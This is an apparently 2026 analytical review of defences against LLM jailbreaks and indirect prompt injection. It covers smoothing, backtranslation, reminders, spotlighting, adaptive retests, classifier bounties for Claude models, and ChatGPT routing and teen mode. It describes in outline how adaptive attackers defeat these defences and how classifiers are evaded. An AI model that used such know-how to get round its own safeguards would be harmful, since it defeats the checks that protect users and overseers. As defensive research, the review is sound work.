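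SmoothLLM takes $N$ times as much computation, and the model has to work from damaged text. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and quality. However, the paraphrases still contain the same argument, so failures across them can be correlated too.

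### Guessing the request from the answer

An attacker chooses the prompt but has less control over the answer. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) therefore used the answer to infer the request. The target model first answers the prompt as usual. If it doesn't refuse, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request might have produced it. The target model then receives the guessed request, which should no longer contain the disguise. If it refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original prompt. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged. Since bad guesses would cause needless refusals, the system ignores a guess if the first answer would be too improbable as a response to it.

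Wang and colleagues compared this with two of the earlier defences, using 50 harmful requests. The attacker was a language model that revised its prompt after each reply, in 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each. In one test it practised on the undefended model, and in the other on the defended system. These are the results for Vicuna 13B:

| Defence | Blocked, attacker practised without the defence | Blocked, attacker practised on the defence | Quality of ordinary answers (out of 10) | Seconds per ordinary prompt |
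|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 6.80 | 42 |
| SmoothLLM | 76% | 2% | 5.89 | 128 |
| Paraphrasing | 80% | 4% | 6.69 | 45 |
| Backtranslation | 94% | 56% | 6.34 | 87 |

SmoothLLM and paraphrasing lost all their benefit when the attacker could test prompts against them, using at most 60 attempts per request. On Llama 2, which has better safety training than Vicuna, SmoothLLM still blocked 82% of attacks and backtranslation blocked 94%. Paraphrasing blocked 54%, less than the 64% that Llama 2 blocked with no added defence.

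Even the good figures are probably too high, because GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and Wang and colleagues counted any rating below 10 as a blocked attack.

Backtranslation roughly doubled the time per prompt. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the time from 87 to 50 seconds. The defence depends on the target model refusing the plain request. Wang and colleagues also warn that the second model may fail to infer the request from an answer in cipher.

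### Reminders around the user's text

The simplest of the five defences adds a few sentences to the prompt. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT, both before and after the user's message, to be responsible and avoid harmful content. They took the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intention.

Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions to make 580 tests. The reminder reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, from 20% to 5% on GPT-4 and from 14% to 5% on Llama 2, but only from 87% to 70% on Vicuna. Vicuna's developers had not trained it for safety, so it had little safe behaviour for the reminder to trigger. The 67% figure overstates how well jailbreaks of the time worked, because the tests excluded prompts that succeeded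 against ChatGPT 20% of the time or less.

The reminder uses a few dozen extra tokens and had little effect on most of 12 ordinary language tasks. Accuracy fell most, from 72.9% to 69.0%, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because a more cautious model chose "neutral" too often. ChatGPT also talked more about its responsibilities as an AI, which users may find tiresome.

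Xie and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both of which told the model to ignore the instructions surrounding the user's text, and found the reminder generally robust. But both attacks used fixed text that nobody revised after it failed. The reminder did poorly against a multi-step attempt to extract email addresses, reducing the attack's success rate only from 93% to 80%.

### Marking text as data

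Spotlighting addresses a different problem, indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads for an innocent user. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares this to old telephone networks that carried control tones on the same line as speech, so people could make free calls by imitating the tones.

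Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested three ways of marking untrusted text:

- Delimiting puts a symbol at the start and end of the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout it, for example in place of every space, so that a sentence reads "the^meeting^is^on^Tuesday".
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code that the model can read.

In each case the operator uses the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. Attackers also use encoding as a disguise, but here the operator applies it, and its unusual form marks the text as untrusted.

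On GPT-3.5 Turbo, merely telling the model to ignore instructions in a document had almost no effect on the attack success rate. Delimiting halved it, datamarking reduced it from around 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not lower performance on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 could mostly handle the encoded text.

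The test was easy because all 1,000 documents contained variations on a single attack, which told the model to reply with one keyword and nothing else. Hines and colleagues expected real attackers to do better, and they advised against delimiting because anyone who learns the symbol can imitate it. For datamarking, they suggested using a new random marker for each request. A marker of five characters drawn from a set of 30 has $30^5$, or about 24 million, possible values, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing it.

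An unguessable marker helps only if the model uses it to tell data from instructions. Hines and colleagues said they didn't know why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters and found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. If so, spotlighting works much like retokenisation, and an attacker who doesn't know the marker may still be able to find wording that works despite the breaks.

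### The retest of twelve defences

Most of these results come from static tests, in which the attacks are fixed in advance. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one.

The researchers attacked the defences using three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the approach they thought most likely to work, adapted it and put no tight limit on computing power. Three defences changed the prompt, three retrained the model, four were detectors, and two relied on a secret that the attacker was assumed not to know. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled too.

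Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Spotlighting and a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but both let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A safety prompt that its developers had optimised against known attacks failed 96 to 98% of the time. The most resistant detector failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

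Of the five defences described above, only spotlighting was among the twelve. Nasr and colleagues mention only delimiters when describing it, the form that Hines and colleagues themselves had advised against, so the result may not apply to encoding or random markers. Wang and colleagues' smaller test is still the best evidence from adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM, paraphrasing and backtranslation.

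Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. A 95% attack success rate is therefore little guide to how often an ordinary attacker with an hour would succeed, but it does show that the original near-zero rates were not evidence of robustness.

### Newer defences

Researchers have continued to publish prompt-rewriting defences in 2026, and some now test them adaptively. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, put spotlighting and a safety reminder around every request, then had the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and withhold it if harmful. They used 300 harmful tasks. In the static test each task came with one fixed prompt, while in the adaptive test another language model had up to ten attempts at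 each task. They measured wrong refusals on 250 harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B they found:

| Defence | Tasks obtained, one fixed prompt | Tasks obtained, up to ten attempts | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

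On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the static test even ranked two defences in the wrong order. Paraphrasing, which Bayoumi and colleagues tested only statically, lowered Qwen's rate only slightly, from 34.0% to 31.3%. This is to be expected, since their test prompts were in ordinary language and contained no fragile string that rewording could break.

The attacker gained more from repeated attempts than from learning from the model's replies. Under the layered defence, an attacker that never saw the replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled tasks, so an operator can't prevent this by making refusals less informative.

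*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) also includes a small adaptive test. A hardened prompt cut the success rate of injected instructions from 61% to 14%, but two injections written to overcome it raised the rate to 22% and 43%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested spotlighting and several other defences against both static and adaptive attacks, and warns that a defence chosen for its results against static attacks can fail once an attacker optimises against it.

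In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested a defence much more widely, but only against attacks that were not adapted to it. Their system inserts punctuation at a few points in the prompt, much as SmoothLLM changes random characters, but it follows one fixed rule and uses one copy of the prompt. To find the rule, they started with random candidates and repeatedly combined and altered the ones that best suppressed harmful answers. They tested it on 33 open models and 22 types of attack, with a judge model scoring compliance from 0 to 10. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, while the average score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Reš and colleagues do not claim that the defence withstands an attacker who knows the rule. That attacker could predict exactly what the model will receive, which SmoothLLM's random changes prevent.

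Other recent defences edit documents instead of the user's request. *CausalArmor* (2026) has a model rewrite tool outputs to remove instructions and keep only the relevant facts. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) argues for deleting only the injected sentences, because blocking a 50-page financial report over one of them leaves the user with nothing. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that a cruder edit, stripping special characters from untrusted text, made attacks less successful but greatly reduced usefulness, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

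A defence can also work without relying on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to make models reveal secrets in their prompts, under nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case for a filter because the operator knows the secret and can search for it, whereas there is no list of all the ways to explain how to make a weapon.

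### Whether a weak layer is worth having

Jain and colleagues argued that a defence is useful if it makes attacks require much more computation, even if a determined attacker can still succeed. Their nonsense-string attack needed 513,000 model evaluations, so a defence that multiplied this number would be useful. Robey and colleagues similarly noted that an attacker needs about 256,000 queries to find one string, while SmoothLLM needs 20 or fewer to defeat it.

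Those sums apply to one expensive attack. Wang and colleagues' attacker needed at most 60 attempts, and Bayoumi and colleagues ran theirs, a free model with 7 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. Attackers can also share a prompt that works, so only the first has to pay to find it.

The argument is stronger for people who try once or twice and give up. The layered defence cut the success of a single fixed prompt on Qwen from 34.0% to 9.7%. If attempts succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

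$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

or 98% without the defence and 64% with it. The measured figures were lower, at 74.3% and 45.0%, presumably because some tasks resist nearly every wording. Correlated failures weaken SmoothLLM's vote, but here the attacker's failures are correlated, which helps the defender. Repeated attempts also leave a trail of refused requests that an operator can notice. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defence.

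The extra layer also raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless questions from 9.6% to 19.6%, although ordinary traffic contains far fewer questions that look harmful than the test did. Jain and colleagues suggested rewriting only the prompts that a detector flags, to limit the damage. Bayoumi and colleagues tried this in an early version of their system. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the team removed the classifier and applied the defence to every prompt.

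## Adversarial tests of request classifiers before release

Bayoumi and colleagues gave up on their classifier, but Anthropic uses classifiers for a few especially dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and hacking. It trains these classifiers itself and pays people to attack them before release.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these classifiers. The developers first write a constitution, a plain-language list of restricted and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list is essential because a classifier trained only on what to block tends to refuse too much.

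A language model without safety training then writes requests on every subject in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The developers add versions of these examples that they have translated, paraphrased or altered with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier also learns from disguised requests. Another model generates new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for examples from real attackers.

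Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the request before the main model answers. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Training minimises

$$\lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

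where $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens. $L_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as the estimate moves away from the truth, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which steadies the training.

The software can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. The software stops the answer at the second token, even though the estimate falls back below the threshold at the third. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest one so far, so that a brief false alarm counts as much in training as it does in use.

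The developers chose the thresholds for the two classifiers last. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, could rise by at most half a percentage point.

### The first bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws). Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be between 3,200 and 7,400.

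None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant's reports together answered six. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The bounty asked for universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose that an attacker gets a detailed answer to each step with probability 0.6, the best participant's rate, and needs one for all ten steps. The chance of success is

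$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that imperfect classifiers can greatly reduce the danger. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and my figure also leaves out retries, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. A system that refuses so much should be hard to break, but the refusals also made it unsellable. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. They tested the main model on 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, using techniques absent from the training data. It blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation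 required by 23.7%.

These figures describe the improved classifiers, which nobody attacked in the bounty because it tested a different system. The 95% comes from attacks prepared in advance, which Nasr and colleagues showed to be a poor guide to robustness. The 0.38 points apply only to the chemical-weapons rules. With the bounty's wider set of weapons, the improved system's false positive rate was about 1.74%.

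### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran further bounties on the two-classifier design and found more serious flaws (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). This was partly because the second classifier read the answer without the request, and some answers make sense only alongside the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then monitors the answer in the context of that request. This used about 50% more computing.

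To save computing, they screen everything with a lightweight classifier first and pass only what looks suspicious to the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing and the user still gets an answer.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe. A separate classifier has to process the text again from the beginning, whereas a probe reuses work that the main model has already done. At token $t$, the software joins the main model's activations from all its layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes

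$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Training sets only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A higher score means that harm is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that computing the score takes 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

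The label on a training example covers a whole exchange, but the harm may start halfway through. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate the opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and giving each position in the text a weight

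$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. This is the same softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. With $\tau = 1$, a position that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, since one flag ends the answer.

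The probe alone did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either, and better than two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system uses a weighted sum of their scores:

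$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the total is −0.15, so a confident second opinion can cancel the probe's alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial separate from the live safeguards. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the system would have refused 50. The bounties this time used eight questions, and a flaw counted as high-risk if one attack answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

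| System | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest improvement is in compute. The new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with around 24% for the older classifiers. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, but the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, so most of that gain did not come from the probe.

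The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 12\%$$

A system no better than the old one could therefore have produced this result by luck. The attempts weren't independent, since each participant builds on earlier attempts. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the bounties.

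A bounty can also miss flaws that other attackers find. No participant in the bounty on the third system found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The June 2026 tests of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking use the same two stages. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines what the probe flags. Anthropic trained this second model mainly on long tasks in which the AI acts as an agent, because such tasks enable the most widespread abuse.

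For the tests, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks, some needing a few actions and others long sequences. It kept them within the usual ability of its older models, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. Most of the testers used these tasks, but they differed in their access and in which model they attacked:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
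|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | A jailbreak for single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer task |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
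| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

No tester in the table had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic published these results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was still working on its attack and thought that changes might make it succeed on complete tasks.

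The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. When the safeguards blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% completion rate against Fable 5 a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

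### How all of these results can be true

The institute's first success is consistent with the bounties' near-total failure because the two tests measured different things. The institute counted answers to single questions about hacking. A bounty participant had to get the model to finish a task, so the institute's first jailbreak might not have earned a bounty. The institute also had no reliable success on complete long tasks.

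The attackers also differed in skill and tools. Anthropic estimates that the public bounty's 100,000 attempts took around 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The institute used cybersecurity experts and combined manual work with automated methods. The experts who broke Cunningham and colleagues' earlier system had already shown that many quick attempts are a poor substitute for a few days of skilled work.

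The private bounty adds very little evidence. If each of its 2,000 submissions had the public bounty's success rate of 2 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no successes would be 96%. Even at 50 times that rate, the chance would be about 13%. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks on participants and the bounty's short running time kept the number of attempts low.

The public bounty had enough attempts, but participants attacked Opus 4.8 as a substitute for Fable 5. The two models had the same second-stage classifier, and their probes were trained on the same data. However, each probe reads its own model's activations, so the two may miss different requests. The models' own training to refuse may also differ.

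The unnamed partner's result is compatible with the institute's because the partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, which a developer can train against, while the institute developed a new one.

The automated attacker is best suited to comparing models, because it is equally persistent against each and Anthropic can rerun it after every change. It is less useful for predicting how well human attackers will do. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so Fable 5's safeguards may be unusually good at stopping this kind of attacker.

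The effect of a block also depends on where the flagged request goes next and how early the block comes. On most interfaces, Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, the model on which the automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks. Anthropic therefore concludes only that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. On a standard exploit-writing test with undisguised requests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

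Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They lasted a few hours against the institute on single questions, so Anthropic's expectation can hold only for longer tasks. The institute warned against using the times it recorded to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

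After a jailbreak led to US export controls and, later that month, the withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is for a known technique and may not hold for altered versions of it.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the value of access

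OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier flags content about high-risk subjects such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the flagged content. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' own system checks for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, but a subject filter also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the second stage. The two designs may be converging, since Anthropic describes the probe in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, as escalating anything related to cybersecurity.

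When the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it far more access than a bounty participant gets. The testers had unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that they could test others separately.

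Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning and switch off parts of the system can find which layer failed and why, which helps the developer repair it. They can also find flaws much faster than outsiders could, so the time they take is a poor estimate of how long a real attacker without that access would need. Participants in a bounty program are closer to a real attacker's position, though the program's rules can leave them weaker than a determined criminal.

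### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Counting jailbreaks treats a trick that unlocks one textbook exercise the same as one that unlocks everything. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
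- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The first score depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was made public in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A zero on this measure puts the whole jailbreak at level 0.

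A scale like this makes the June results easier to compare. The institute's jailbreak worked on several kinds of question but took experts to develop, while the two from the public bounty each worked on one simple task. The emphasis on breadth is better suited to weapons that take many steps to make than to hacking, where a single working exploit can do great damage. Anthropic allows for this by letting assessors raise a score, but not lower it, when one output is dangerous enough by itself. Scores still depend partly on judgement, and a company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low grades.

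The same post explains why the classifiers block some requests that Anthropic considers harmless. They sort requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits; low-risk dual uses; and benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic intends to block the first two groups, but the classifiers also block much of the third and some of the fourth, as a safety margin that Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin should make jailbreaks harder to find, so a test result is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

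### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has kept the same arrangement in later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The published tests of Fable 5.1 help show whether a developer can narrow the safety margin without making the system easier to break.

Fable 5.1 permits searches for flaws in source code, which mostly help defenders, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. It also blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did. Even so, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against a revised version of the automated attacker. The comparison is fair because Anthropic replaced some of the tasks and reran the test on both models, but the June figure of 5% comes from the old set of tasks.

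Outside testers had little success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything usable as a weapon. Gray Swan, which hosted the June bounties, used an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies. The attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both dual-use, and produced no working exploit in 24 other scenarios.

In about 74 hours of testing, Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests, found no universal jailbreak and reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work and six had produced no working exploit. The other four had produced working exploits, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well alone, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution unimportant, but it reports no test of this.

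The June bounties would not have counted those four exploits, because their rules required the model under attack to do all the important intellectual work. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but real attackers can use several models, so such a bounty will miss some of what they could achieve.

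## Usage records from products that switch model or mode

Usage records show how safeguards affect people who aren't trying to get past them, such as how often a harmless question goes to a weaker model. Tests before release mostly measure what attackers can get past the safeguards. The most complete records cover ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the figures come from the companies that run them.

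### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT stopped relying on users to pick a model from a menu. A router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the difficulty of the question, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calls these models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking and describes them as successors to GPT-4o and o3. Developers who used the API got direct access to the thinking models, so they chose the model themselves.

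Few people had chosen a reasoning model themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the daily share of free users who used one had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The router evidently changed which models people used, but these figures don't show whether it sent the right questions to the reasoning model. Many users also disliked losing the choice of model, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

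In September 2025, OpenAI started using the router for safety as well. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the router sends conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. Some subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed another model answering when they wrote about their feelings, and objected that nobody had asked them. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it.

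OpenAI also improved the default model, so a person in distress whom the router missed would at least have reached a better one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on October 3, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, cut by 65 to 80% the number of responses that fell short of the company's standard.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers could set the model's effort with a slider by August 2026. OpenAI ran the safety tests for that release at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. The published safety scores therefore don't cover the higher settings that subscribers can choose.

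In the same release, OpenAI simulated long, adversarial conversations about self-harm and measured the share of replies that complied with its policies. The share fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. Both results could be right, because OpenAI built the simulations from cases that its models handled badly. If the new model got worse only in the hardest conversations, the average over ordinary ones might hardly change.

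From February 2026, OpenAI also rerouted some requests that might involve hacking from GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company then built on its Codex safeguards to protect a general-purpose model in ChatGPT and the API.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been able to tighten restrictions without changing models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Astra was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. These users keep the strongest model for everything else. But mistakenly flagging a user affects all of that person's security work, rather than the one answer affected by mistakenly flagging a message.

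### A mode chosen by age

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT turns the mode on if users give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A machine-learning model that OpenAI introduced in January 2026 makes this estimate from the age of the account, the times of day when the account is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the user's stated age.

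Adults whom the system wrongly places in the teen mode can leave it by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). OpenAI can therefore learn about its false positives from appeals, but hardly anything about its false negatives, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to report the mistake.

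ChatGPT's teen mode consists of settings, added instructions, classifiers and interface changes, not a separate model. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and the teen can't turn it off. OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to flirt with teens, make them rely on it emotionally or present itself as having feelings. It should also suggest breaks and offer Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Parents who link their account to the teen's can set hours for study and hours without ChatGPT, and should receive an alert if the teen seems to be in serious danger.

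OpenAI published its first under-18 test scores on August 6, for the models then entering ChatGPT. A score of 1 means that every response met the standard for teenagers:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
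| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |

OpenAI adds that it observed no statistically significant differences, which is odd given that the eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. If the scores are simple proportions of independent examples, a difference that large would be significant with more than about 50 examples per model, so either the test is very small or OpenAI's statement doesn't apply to it.

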